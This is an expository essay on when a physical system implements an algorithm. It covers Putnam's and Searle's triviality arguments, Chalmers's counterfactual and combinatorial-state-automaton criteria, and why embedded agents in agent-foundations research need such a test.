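# When does a physical world run a given algorithm? Counterfactual and causal criteria for implementation

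## What does it mean to ask whether an agent's algorithm is running in a hypothetical world?

In the philosophy of computation, implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system runs. A pocket calculator implements an algorithm for addition, and a laptop implements the programs open on it. An algorithm is a mathematical object without mass or position, so something about the calculator's metal and currents must make it true that the calculator runs the algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the search for that something the problem of computational implementation. Hilary Putnam offered one of the earliest answers in the 1960s. Many later answers also require that the system's parts would have changed as the computation prescribes had circumstances been different.

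Philosophers took up the problem largely because of its bearing on minds. If running the right computation is enough to have a mind, then what has a mind depends on what runs that computation. The problem also arises in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealized reasoner should learn and act. Researchers in this field study agents that are themselves physical processes inside the world they are trying to learn about. Such an agent considers many possible worlds, and for each one it has to determine whether its own algorithm runs there and, if so, where.

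### Physical events and percepts

A world hypothesis is a complete candidate description of a physical world, usually a law of change plus an initial state. Take one such hypothesis, W, and apply the law step by step. The result is the position of every particle, or the value of every field, at every later moment. An agent that weighs W against its rivals uses Bayes' rule:

P(W | o) ∝ P(o | W) · P(W)

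Here P(W) is the agent's degree of belief in W before it looks, and o stands for its percepts, such as pixel values from a camera. P(o | W) is difficult to evaluate because W describes particles and fields, and nothing in it is labelled "what the agent sees". In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a conversation with Filan (2022), Kosoy observed that no theory in physics is phrased in terms of what her eyes will see when she turns her head by two degrees. To get a number for P(o | W), the agent needs a bridge hypothesis B, which links its percepts to particular physical states in W. The agent can then evaluate P(o | W, B).

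Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, discusses such claims with the help of an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai's percepts are a stream of colours (C for cyan, Y for yellow, M for magenta), and so far the stream has run

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai wants to predict the next four colours. It starts by believing it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid, where each tile is white, black or grey and its next state depends on the tiles directly beside, above and below it. Cai also supposes that each group of four colours comes from its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order.

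Hypothesis A has a very simple bridge from tiles to colours. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow, and grey tiles look magenta. Under this bridge, the southern tile stays black, the western tile stays white, the northern tile goes white, white, black, white, and the eastern tile alternates between grey and white. The law of change has to produce all of this, so it is complicated. Hypothesis B has a more complicated bridge but a much simpler law. Both hypotheses account for all sixteen colours, but they differ on what the grid looks like and what Cai will see next.

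Until the new colours arrive, only the prior can separate A from B. Suppose that each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior weight, and that (with invented figures) A uses 40 bits for its law and 5 for its bridge, while B uses 15 and 30. The totals are equal, so the agent has no preference. If the prior penalised bridge bits more heavily than law bits, the agent would prefer A, and if it penalised them less, the agent would prefer B. If the penalty on bridges is too small, an agent can defend the view that the universe consists of a single apricot, each of whose atoms has its own bridge to some rich experience. If it is too large, the agent favours a world made of a series of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states, because the bridge is then trivial.

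Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think that in a world like ours, a bridge from physics to the agent's observations probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. A bridge to a random clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as a bridge to a robot's camera, so before it has data, the agent considers itself about as likely to be the dust as the robot. Hypotheses phrased in terms of percepts can also add odd exceptions to physical laws using few extra bits. Kosoy's example is a towel thrown over the camera. "All pixels are black" is a very short description, so "physics as usual until all pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes" is barely longer than "physics as usual", even though a physicist would find a law that singles out one camera and one towel absurd.

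A bridge that takes a few thousand bits to specify might be tolerable for an ideal inductor, which makes only about that many bits' worth of mistakes before learning it. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners can do far worse. An agent that must guess an n-digit password, with no reward until it succeeds, needs time that grows exponentially with n, although the password's description grows only in proportion to n. A fast enough learner would avoid this problem, but Bensinger raises others that speed might not solve. If programmers permanently separate physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses, they may give the two kinds the wrong relative weights. A framework that suits one sort of brain may fail once the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware. It is also unclear what would make one bridge the correct one.

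Bensinger nonetheless found no clear way to do without them. An agent needs one process that delivers data and another that the data revise. Without a link between the two, Cai would collect its colours and learn nothing from them. The only possible alternative he knew of was updateless decision theory, in which an agent does not revise hypotheses at all, but he said he did not understand it well enough to judge.

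### An agent that looks for itself

Kosoy's proposal connects physical hypotheses to an agent's percepts without a hand-written bridge. The agent knows its own source code, so it can take a hypothesis stated in purely physical terms, search the world it describes for places where that code is running, and note which inputs the code receives there. Those inputs are the percepts the agent should expect if the hypothesis is true. If the code runs nowhere in a world, the agent doesn't exist there and can more or less ignore that world. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of agents with joint beliefs about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world, is one attempt to make this search precise.

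In the notation above, the bridge B no longer has a separate prior. A general test takes a world W and an algorithm, and lists the places in W where the algorithm runs and the inputs at each place. If none of these places has the input o, then P(o | W) is zero. If several do, the agent still has to decide how to reason about its copies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as a separate problem, called anthropic reasoning.

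The agent's conclusions about which world it is in now depend on the test for whether a world runs its algorithm. If the test finds the algorithm in every stone, with every possible input, then every world is consistent with every percept and the agent can't learn anything from experience. If the test is too strict, it finds no instance of the algorithm in the true world, and the agent rules out the world it lives in.

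Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, encountered the same gap while trying to state the larger task of naturalized induction, in which a learner uses sensory data to learn about a universe that contains and computes it. Stating the task precisely requires specifying which environments a given algorithm might find itself in. He suggests that these may be the Turing machines (idealized computers with an unlimited tape) that "embed" the algorithm, but he doesn't define embedding and reports that intuitions about it have been difficult to formalize.

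This question does not arise for agents modeled as separate from their world. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model of induction, the environment is a Turing machine that writes bits on an output tape, and the agent reads them one at a time and predicts the next. Each machine M starts with weight 2^(−L), where L is the length of M in bits, and the agent discards M as soon as M writes a bit that differs from the one observed. Because the percept is the bit on the tape, the agent can compare M with the data without a bridge from physical states to percepts, and M need not contain the agent. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known ideal agent built on Solomonoff's scheme, adds a channel for actions but keeps the agent separate from its environment. If such an agent is connected to a real camera, a program that predicts the pixels from physics will have a bridge mixed in with the physics. The agent scores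 the program on its output, so it never has to ask what makes the bridge correct.

The wall also allows the agent to be bigger than its environment, and so to hold an exact model of it. According to *Embedded Agency*, no agent inside the world can do this. Soares gives the example of a Solomonoff inductor restricted to machines that take at most t steps per turn. The inductor runs for more than t steps per turn, so the world that contains it does too, and the inductor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

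### Automata, mappings and implementation

Philosophers usually begin with the simplest kind of computation. A finite-state automaton (FSA) is an abstract machine with finitely many unstructured states and a rule giving the next state, with or without inputs and outputs. The plainest interesting case has two states, A and B, no inputs, and the rule that A leads to B and B leads to A. A slightly richer two-state automaton keeps track of whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s:

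| Old state | Input | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even | 0 |
| Even | 1 | Odd | 1 |
| Odd | 0 | Odd | 1 |
| Odd | 1 | Even | 0 |

Suppose a desk lamp has a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Connecting the lamp with the table requires a mapping, a rule that assigns states of a physical system to states of an abstract computation. In one such mapping, the open switch counts as Even and the closed switch as Odd. Each second counts as input 1 if the button is pressed once and as input 0 if it is not pressed. A lit bulb counts as output 1 and a dark bulb as output 0.

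Most of the later debate builds on or attacks the definition in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993). Under this definition, a physical system implements an FSA if its internal states, inputs and outputs can be mapped to those of the FSA so that, for every line of the table, being in a state and receiving an input that map to the left-hand side reliably causes the system to enter a state and produce an output that map to the right-hand side. The lamp meets this definition if its wiring is sound. Whether a system qualifies depends heavily on what "reliably causes" means and on how freely the mapping can be chosen.

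The lamp also shows how an agent could read percepts off a world. Suppose an agent's whole algorithm is the parity table and its percepts so far are 0, 1, 1. These percepts fit a hypothetical world in which this lamp is the only system that implements the table, and its button is left alone for one second, then pressed once in each of the next two. They don't fit a world in which the same lamp's button is pressed three times. The mapping that makes the lamp an implementation already identifies the presses as inputs, so no separate rule is needed to translate presses into percepts.

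### What a usable test must do

A criterion for implementation must rule out rocks, at least for computations as complex as an agent's. Chalmers grants that every physical system implements the one-state automaton, and that most implement the two-state automaton that alternates between its states. This is harmless as long as few systems implement complex computations. Whether that holds is disputed, because Putnam and John Searle both gave triviality arguments, which purport to show that nearly every object meets the usual conditions for implementing nearly every computation.

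A test for whether a world runs an algorithm must count ordinary computers as running their programs, and it must not depend on what they are made of. Sprevak's *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012) describes a machine of brass wheels and cogs whose changes of state have the same structure as the electrical activity in a desktop computer running Microsoft Word. On the usual view of implementation, the brass machine runs Word too. An agent needs a test this permissive because it may not yet know whether it consists of transistors or of something that no engineer has thought of, and a test that required silicon would assume the answer to what the agent is trying to find out.

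The answer must also depend only on the world hypothesis and the algorithm, not on anyone's interests or interpretation. Sprevak sets the same requirement for cognitive science, because a science that explains minds by the computations brains run cannot then explain the running of a computation by what some mind takes it to be. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, also insists on objective criteria. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural groupings of physical states, so he does not dismiss strange groupings as "unnatural". The agent also needs objective criteria because a hypothetical world comes with no manual or engineer to specify which voltage means 1. If the agent chose the reading that best suited its percepts, it would again be writing bridges by hand.

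Finally, the test has to identify the physical states that carry the agent's inputs. The philosophical literature is less helpful here, because it can often stop at whether a brain or a wall runs a certain program. Chalmers says it is generally useful to restrict how physical inputs map onto formal ones, but sets the matter aside as unimportant for his purposes. The mapping matters for the agent because all its evidence comes through its inputs, and knowing that the algorithm is running may not settle what those inputs are. For example, suppose an automaton copies its latest input into its state and its output. A lever that lights a bulb when it is up and darkens it when it is down implements this automaton whether "up" and "lit" count as 1 or as 0, but the two mappings assign opposite values to every percept. An algorithm with less symmetry would leave less room for this, but Chalmers's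 definition doesn't guarantee that all acceptable mappings will give the agent the same percepts.

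## Why is matching physical states to computational states not enough?

The least demanding test for implementation requires only a mapping from a system's physical states to an automaton's states under which their transitions match. If the automaton's rule takes state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a physical state mapped to A, it must next enter one mapped to B. Putnam gave this account in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the simple mapping account. A physical system usually has far more states than an automaton, so the mapping may assign many physical states to the same automaton state, and the account places no limit on which ones.

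In the 1970s Ian Hinckfuss suggested that a pail of water in the sun might, by chance, briefly run the program of a human mind under a suitable grouping of states, because so much goes on among its molecules. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movement had the same structure as the program. Neither gave a proof, but Putnam did in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*.

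### Putnam's rock

Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton without inputs and outputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock in a field. He starts from two physical principles. The principle of continuity is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, except perhaps at scattered points. The principle of noncyclical behaviour is that the system is never in the same maximal state twice, meaning its total physical condition in perfect detail never repeats. Putnam bases the second principle on the claim that signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and keep changing it.

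Putnam argues that a rock runs an automaton between 12:00 and 12:07. The automaton has two states, A and B, and each leads to the other. Starting from A, seven steps give the sequence ABABABA.

1. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of all maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, let s2 be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7.
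2. By the principle of noncyclical behaviour, no maximal state belongs to two of these sets. At each moment, then, the rock is in exactly one of the seven interval states.
3. Define physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock spends the first minute in a, the second in b, the third in a, and so on. Under the mapping, its history reads ABABABA.

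The second step keeps the mapping unambiguous. Chrisley explains in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* that if s2 and s3 shared a maximal state, a rock in that state would be in A and B at once.

The same method works whichever automaton we choose. Suppose the rule is that A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. If we assign s1, s4 and s7 to A, s2 and s5 to B, and s3 and s6 to C, the same rock runs ABCABCA during the same seven minutes. Some critics complain that Putnam's states change their meaning with the time of day, but Chalmers thinks they misread him, because the times serve only to pick out the sets. Each set is then a fixed collection of physical conditions, and the rock is either in one of those conditions or not.

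If the theorem is true, it causes problems well outside the philosophy of mind. Computer scientists work hard to find faster algorithms for problems such as placing n queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, points out that this work would be pointless, because a rock would already be running both the slow algorithms and the fast ones. Likewise, an agent that searched a world hypothesis for an inputless algorithm would find it in every object in that world.

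Putnam accepted that, besides the match, being in a must cause the rock to go into b, and he used the principle of continuity to argue that it does. Suppose a mathematically omniscient being knows that the rock is in a at some moment and knows the conditions at the rock's surface at that moment. According to Putnam, this being can work out the rock's maximal state. Given the surface conditions at later times as well, it can calculate that the rock will go into b.

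Chrisley objects that this is a very weak notion of causation. In an example he takes from Putnam, Smith drops a stone on a glass and his face twitches at the same moment. If the only possibilities are that both the drop and the twitch happen or that neither does, the omniscient being can predict the broken glass from the twitch as well as from the drop. Most people would say that only the falling stone broke the glass, but Putnam accepts that the formalism of mathematical physics does not distinguish the drop's relation to the breaking from the twitch's. Chrisley also doubts the principle of noncyclical behaviour, because he thinks Putnam can guarantee it only by counting a state's position in time as part of the state. Chalmers is willing to grant the principle, since the theorem would be striking even if it held only for noncyclic systems.

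### Strong conditionals

Chalmers traces the problem to the word "if" in the simple mapping account, which requires that if the system is in state a, it goes into state b. Read as a material conditional, this is true as long as b followed a every time a occurred between 12:00 and 12:07. Chalmers requires a strong conditional, under which the system would go from a to b however it came to be in a. He compares this with the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

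Putnam's rock does not meet this demand even for the transitions it actually makes. At 12:03 it passes from s3, which is part of a, to s4, which is part of b, under the sunshine and wind of that minute. Had a hailstorm begun at 12:03, the rock might have gone from a into a condition that belongs to none of the seven sets. The omniscient being could predict b only because Putnam let it know the surface conditions during the following minute. Chalmers regards this as cheating, and as scarcely more informative than telling the being the rock's next state. A rock that warms from one temperature to the next on a sunny morning has the same defect, because it might well cool from the same starting temperature in the evening.

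Putnam's method also fails for lines of the machine table that the run never uses. Suppose the table also has C leading to D and D leading to E. A run that starts in A alternates between A and B forever, so the method assigns no physical state to C, D or E. One could pick physical conditions that the rock never enters and call them C and D. On the material reading, "if the rock is in C, it goes into D" would then be true because the rock is never in C. The strong reading requires that a rock placed in C would go into D, and there is no reason to think it would.

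Chalmers therefore revises the definition to cover every line of the table, as in the version that the desk lamp met. Putnam's rock matches only a trace, the list of states that the automaton goes through on one run. A pocket calculator used only once, to add 2 and 2, is an adding machine partly because of what it would have done with 3 and 5.

Chrisley tests whether this demand is reasonable with the example of an animated Turing machine on a computer screen. Each picture corresponds to a state of the machine, and the pictures follow one another in the right order. But people would say that the screen depicts a Turing machine, not that it is one, because the picture of one state does not produce the picture of the next. He adds that the difference matters because to say that a system runs a program is normally to predict what it will do. Someone who keeps extending the mapping to fit whatever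 the rock does next can guarantee that the rock will be in A at noon tomorrow, but learns nothing about its physical condition at that time.

Putnam foresaw an objection from counterfactuals and replied that they depend on how similar various possible worlds are to the actual one, which he considered hopelessly vague. He had in mind the counterfactual that if the system had not been in state a, it would not have gone into state b. Chalmers instead uses conditionals that cover all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in a, whether or not they resemble the actual situation. He therefore does not need to rank worlds by similarity.

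The same demand probably rules out the wall as an implementation of WordStar. Chalmers thinks the wall's states almost certainly lack the required transitions, even if someone can match them to the program's states. Searle allowed that a tighter definition that mentions causal relations among program states could probably avoid the conclusion that everything runs every program. He thought this was irrelevant, because in his view a physical state counts as computational only when an observer interprets it that way. Chrisley answers that whether anyone does interpret an object as a particular machine depends on observers, but whether the object could be interpreted that way, under strict enough rules, also depends on the object. Although very many objects could be interpreted as a given Turing machine with 25 states under such rules, vastly more could not.

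### A clock and a dial

Chalmers shows that a system needs only two simple parts to pass the stricter test. One is a clock, a subsystem that reliably goes through a sequence of distinct states whatever the environment does. The other is a dial, a subsystem with arbitrarily many states that stays in whichever one it is put in. He thinks most physical systems probably contain both, since radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

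He then proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. In condition [i, j], the clock is in its i-th state and the dial is in its j-th. The clock advances while the dial stays fixed, so [1, 1] leads to [2, 1], then to [3, 1], and so on. He assumes that the dial is at 1 on the actual run and maps [1, 1] to the automaton's initial state, [2, 1] to the next state, and so on along the row of conditions with the dial at 1. If some state of the automaton has not come up by the end of the row, he maps [1, 2] to that state and fills the second row with its successors. If another state is still missing, he starts a third row with it. The procedure ends because the automaton has finitely many states.

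For an automaton in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, D to E, and E to A, two rows are enough:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 | Clock 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Dial 2 | C | D | E | A | B | A |

The dial stays at 1 throughout the actual run, so the system never enters C. The strong conditional for C is still true, because the only physical condition mapped to C is [1, 2], and a system put into that condition would go to [2, 2], which maps to D. The conditionals for A also hold, because each A in the table has a B to its right.

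The last column is an exception because [6, 2] maps to A and so must lead to a condition that maps to B, but the table does not cover [7, 2]. Chalmers solves this by assuming a clock that never runs out of states, so each row goes on forever and each state of the automaton corresponds to an infinite disjunction of physical conditions. He considers this fairly realistic because most continuous systems probably contain such a clock.

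Putnam's result therefore survives in a slightly weaker form, even though every conditional in the proof is strong, because an automaton without inputs has hardly any structure for a physical system to match. Each state has exactly one successor, and every path eventually enters a cycle. At most, there are several such paths, some of which may join. Chalmers concludes that inputless automata are the wrong formalism for describing a mind. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person's whole life, but it would lack the person's capacity to have acted differently if events had gone differently.

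Chalmers argues that even a person who has a mind but is blind, deaf and paralysed can be treated as having inputs. He draws the boundary of the system further in and counts stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as input. The person may receive no signals there, but a signal would still change what happens next.

### Inputs and a memory

A system whose internal states change only with its clock and dial cannot implement even a simple automaton with inputs, such as the even-odd automaton that the desk lamp implements. Suppose the clock's first state maps to Even. The system must next be in a state that maps to Even if the input is 0, and in one that maps to Odd if the input is 1. But the clock goes into its second state in both cases, and that state cannot map to both Even and Odd.

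Putnam knew that his theorem did not extend to automata with inputs and outputs. A physical system must at least be able to receive the inputs and produce the outputs, and he thought that one could not map these as freely as internal states. His narrower claim was that a system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way implements every automaton with that dependence, whatever the automaton's inner workings.

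His target was functionalism, the view that mental states consist in a certain functional organization. Behaviourism identifies them with dispositions to behave. Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that computational functionalism was meant to improve on behaviourism by taking account of the algorithm that comes between input and output. If every system with the right behaviour runs every such algorithm, computational functionalism is no longer an improvement on behaviourism.

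Putnam uses the same construction for these automata. He lets the system run, notes its successive states, and labels them with the states the automaton would go through on the same inputs. Chalmers again objects that this doesn't establish what the system would have done with other inputs. He then repairs the construction, this time by adding an input memory, a subsystem that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A device that makes a separate mark for each input would work.

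A system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that has the right input-output dependence. The notation [1; 0, 1] means that the dial is at 1 and the memory holds the inputs 0 and 1, in that order. For the even-odd automaton, the condition with the dial at 1 and an empty memory maps to Even. Any other condition with the dial at 1 maps to the state the automaton reaches from Even after receiving the recorded inputs. So [1; 0] and [1; 1, 1] map to Even, while [1; 1] and [1; 1, 0] map to Odd. Both states of this automaton are reachable from Even. If an automaton has a state that the inputs can't reach, the condition with the dial at 2 and an empty memory maps to that state, and the same procedure continues from there.

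Every strong conditional about internal states now holds. A system in [1; 1] that receives another 1 goes into [1; 1, 1], however it came to be in [1; 1], and the label changes from Odd to Even as the table requires. The difficulty with the clock doesn't arise, because different inputs always leave the system in different physical conditions. The outputs are correct by assumption, provided that "the right dependence" covers every dial setting and every possible input sequence, not only those on the actual run.

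Chalmers uses two machines to show how strange this result is. The first outputs 0 whatever it receives. The second exhaustively calculates whether the number it receives is prime, but outputs 0 at every step and again at the end, whatever the answer. The two machines have the same input-output dependence, although only the second does any arithmetic.

Now give the first machine a dial and an input memory. Suppose that the prime-tester works by trying each possible divisor in turn, one per step, and that the input is blank while it works. Some of the labels would be:

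| Memory of the zero machine | Output | State of the prime-tester |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | About to divide 9 by 2 |
| 9, blank | 0 | About to divide 9 by 3 |
| 9, blank, blank | 0 | 9 is not prime |
| 7, followed by five blanks | 0 | 7 is prime |

No part of the zero machine divides anything. Whoever writes the table has to do the divisions to know which label each record gets. But the machine still satisfies all the counterfactuals. If the input had been 7 instead of 9, the memory would have held a different record, with the label that the prime-tester's rules require. So the zero machine with its dial and memory implements the prime-tester under the revised definition. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive, but says that "it seems that we are stuck with it".

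An obvious response is that the memory should not count because it makes no difference to what the machine does. Shagrir reports that Chalmers added a requirement of this kind in 2012, under which the memory and the dial must be causally and counterfactually connected to the outputs. This would exclude the zero machine's idle memory, but it also seems to exclude the real prime-tester, whose calculation makes no difference to its output either. Chalmers had raised this difficulty himself in 1996, when he left open whether to add a causal relevance condition.

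The result is much weaker than Putnam's original theorem, because a rock does not have the right outputs. An agent looking for its own algorithm could at least dismiss every object that would respond wrongly to some input, but it could not tell a system that works out its responses from one that has the same responses and keeps a log. Chalmers concludes that any two people with the same behavioural dispositions would implement the same automata, as long as each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket. The same reasoning may extend to a giant lookup table, which lists an output for each series of inputs.

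Strong conditionals exclude so little here because the states of a finite-state automaton have no parts. Each state is a bare label, and the mapping may attach it to any collection of physical conditions whose successors have the right labels. If a clock or a memory gives each physical condition only one possible past, anyone can choose the labels by running the automaton on paper. A real prime-tester might hold the number in one place and the current divisor in another, with changes in each place depending on the contents of the other. The zero machine has no such structure, but a table of labels cannot represent that difference. Chalmers therefore turned to combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components, each with its own rule for how it changes.

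## What does a combinatorial-state automaton require of a physical system?

The state of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) is a list of components. Each component has finitely many possible values, which Chalmers calls substates, and a rule that gives its next value from the current components and inputs. He compares the components to the squares on a Turing machine's tape, or to the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Inputs and outputs can also be lists.

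A very small CSA has no inputs and just two components, S1 and S2, each of which is 0 or 1. If S1' and S2' are the next values, the rules are:

S1' = S1 XOR S2
S2' = S1

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The rules cover four combinations:

| Old S1 | Old S2 | New S1 | New S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
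| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The automaton goes from (1,1) to (0,1), then to (1,0), and then back to (1,1). If it starts in (0,0), it stays there. An engineer could build it from two memory cells and a logic gate, with a high voltage counting as 1. At each tick, the first cell takes the XOR of both cells' old values, and the second cell copies the first cell's old value.

### The implementation condition

For a physical system to implement a CSA, Chalmers requires its internal state to divide into as many parts as the CSA has components, with each part in a distinct physical region. The physical substates of each region must map to the values of the corresponding component, and the system's inputs and outputs must map to those of the CSA. The system must also satisfy a strong conditional for every combination of component values and inputs: if its regions and inputs are in physical states that map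 to that combination, this must cause the system to enter a state and produce an output that map to those the CSA's rules prescribe.

The two-cell circuit has to satisfy four such conditionals, but a run from (1,1) tests only three. The fourth requires that if someone forced both cells to a low voltage, they would stay low. The conditionals also cover changes to one cell at a time. In (0,1), for example, the first cell is about to go high, but if someone forced the second cell low just before the tick, the first would have to stay low.

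When a component depends on only a few others, Chalmers allows a shorter conditional that mentions only those. S2' depends only on S1, so the conditional need only require that a high first cell makes the second cell high at the next tick, whatever the second cell held before.

An FSA can compute anything that a finite CSA can. The two-bit CSA corresponds to an FSA with four bare states, P, Q, R and Z, where P leads to Q, Q to R, R to P, and Z to itself. But the CSA is much harder to implement, because its mapping has less freedom. Suppose a system has two regions, each with ten distinguishable physical conditions, so that the whole system has a hundred. A mapping to the FSA can label each of the hundred separately, which gives 4^100 possible labellings, or about 10^60. A mapping to the CSA labels only the ten conditions in each region, which gives 2^20, or about a million. Those twenty labels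 have to give the right result for every combination of conditions in the two regions.

### Causal topology

The condition allows the regions to be made of anything. Chalmers applies it to Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese carries out a program by hand with marks on paper. He thinks the room contains two CSAs, one in the person's brain and another among the marks. A person makes the changes in the second, but what happens to each mark still depends on the others in the way the program prescribes.

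A circuit and a pile of paper that implement the same CSA have the same causal topology. This is the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. In the two-bit example, S1 depends on itself and S2, while S2 depends only on S1. An implementation must also match the CSA's rules, since replacing XOR with AND would keep the same dependencies but change the transitions.

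Chalmers claims that if we describe a system's parts and their interactions as a CSA, anything else that implements this CSA "will share the causal topology of the original system". *Intentional States* (2019), a blog post that quotes this sentence, objects that a CSA specifies only that state N+1 comes after state N, which is no more a causal relation than the one between 5 and 6. This objection would be reasonable for an FSA without inputs, but a CSA has a separate rule for each component, and an implementation must follow those rules even in combinations of component states that the actual run never reaches.

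### Why each component needs its own region

A clock and a dial implement every FSA without inputs, including the one with states P, Q, R and Z. When the dial is at 1, the clock's successive states map to P, Q, R, P, Q, R and so on. When the dial is at 2, they all map to Z.

To implement the CSA with one component in each region, the clock would have to carry one component and the dial the other. On the run from (1,1), S1 goes through 1, 0, 1 and S2 goes through 1, 1, 0 before the cycle repeats. The dial can't carry either component, because both change during the run and the dial never does.

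Replacing the dial with a second clock doesn't help. We can label the two clocks' states so that the pair goes through (1,1), (0,1), (1,0) on the actual run. But suppose the second clock had started in a state labelled 0 while the first started as usual, in a state labelled 1. From (1,0), the rules require S1 to be 1 at the next tick. The first clock would instead go into the same state as before, labelled 0, because the second clock has no effect on it. No labelling can fix this, because in any implementation the first region's next state must depend on the second region's current state.

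The requirement of separate regions is essential to this result. Suppose that a component could be any feature of the whole system. We could then say that S1 is 1 whenever the clock and dial together are in a condition labelled P or R, and that S2 is 1 whenever they are in one labelled P or Q:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 | Clock 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
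| Dial 2 | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |

Every conditional of the CSA now holds, although neither component has its own physical location. Chalmers shows that the same redescription works for any CSA and any system that implements the corresponding FSA. So without some requirement that the components be independent, a CSA would be no harder to implement than an FSA.

Sprevak makes a similar point by changing the notation. He raises 2 to the power S1 and 3 to the power S2, and multiplies the results. In the two-bit example, (1,1) becomes 6, (0,1) becomes 3, (1,0) becomes 2, and (0,0) becomes 1. The CSA is now an FSA in which 6 leads to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 6, and 1 to itself. The states and transitions are the same, so the CSA is harder to implement only because its components must correspond to independent parts of the physical system. Sprevak considers this requirement the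 most important element of Chalmers's account and is frustrated that it is so hard to spell out.

### Components that move or overlap

Chalmers chose separate regions as the easiest way to ensure independence, but he suspected the choice was too strict. A computer with virtual memory puts a stored value wherever there is free space and tracks its address with a pointer. One component of a program's state may therefore move around the machine while the program runs, so that no fixed region corresponds to it.

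Sprevak adds cases in which components share a region. A machine could encode each component in a different radio frequency and send all the waves through the same space. Mercury delay lines, used as memory in early computers, stored data as pulses that travelled through the same stretch of liquid and differed only in their timing. An agent that required each component to occupy a fixed, separate region might fail to find its algorithm on an ordinary laptop.

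Chalmers suggests two ways to relax the requirement. The first is a more flexible notion of independence, which he doesn't define. The second is a two-stage definition. The laptop would implement, under the usual condition, a complex CSA whose components include the memory cells and the pointers. A purely mathematical relation would then connect this CSA to the simpler one that the program describes. For instance, one would find the value of S1 by looking up its pointer and reading the cell at that address.

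An advantage of the second suggestion is that it involves physics and causation only at the first stage. But the mathematical relation at the second stage also needs limits. A clock that restarts after its sixth state, together with a dial, is a CSA with two components in separate regions. The table above is a mathematical relation between that CSA and the two-bit one. If the second stage allows any relation, the clock and dial implement the two-bit CSA after all. Chalmers leaves the limits open, and later work on causal abstraction is one attempt to supply them.

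### Systems in which every part records every other

Chalmers found that some false implementations remain even when the regions are separate. In these, each region records the contents of every region at every step. Recording only the inputs would not be enough to produce one, because what happens in one region would still not depend on the others.

A false implementation of the two-bit CSA would work as follows. Each region starts with a single digit. At every tick, both regions replace their contents with a copy of the first region's record followed by a copy of the second's. (A divider, left out of the table, marks where one record ends and the next begins.) From (1,1), the run is:

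| Tick | Record in both regions | Label in region 1 | Label in region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 11111111 | 1 | 1 |

The same record can have different labels in different regions. To label a new record, we split it into its two halves, look up the labels the halves had one tick earlier, and apply the CSA's rules to those labels. The regions only copy, and we compute all the XORs when we construct the mapping. Every strong conditional still holds. If someone replaced the record in one region with another, the next record would contain both the replacement and the record it was combined with, so its label would still be correct.

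The records double in length at every tick. With three components they triple, so after 100 steps they are 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times their original length. Chalmers points out that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe. He also argues that any construction of this kind must grow in the same way. With n components that each have k possible values, every component must be able to hold k^n values after one step and k^(n²) after two. The space needed to store k^m values is proportional to m, so the system must become n times larger at each step. For a CSA as complex as a brain, it would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

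Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system is likely to implement a complex CSA in this way. He still thinks his definition should exclude these systems, and he proposes two possible additions without working out either. One would require a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, whereas the false implementations have a patchwork of different mechanisms. The other is a causal relevance condition like the one he considered for FSAs.

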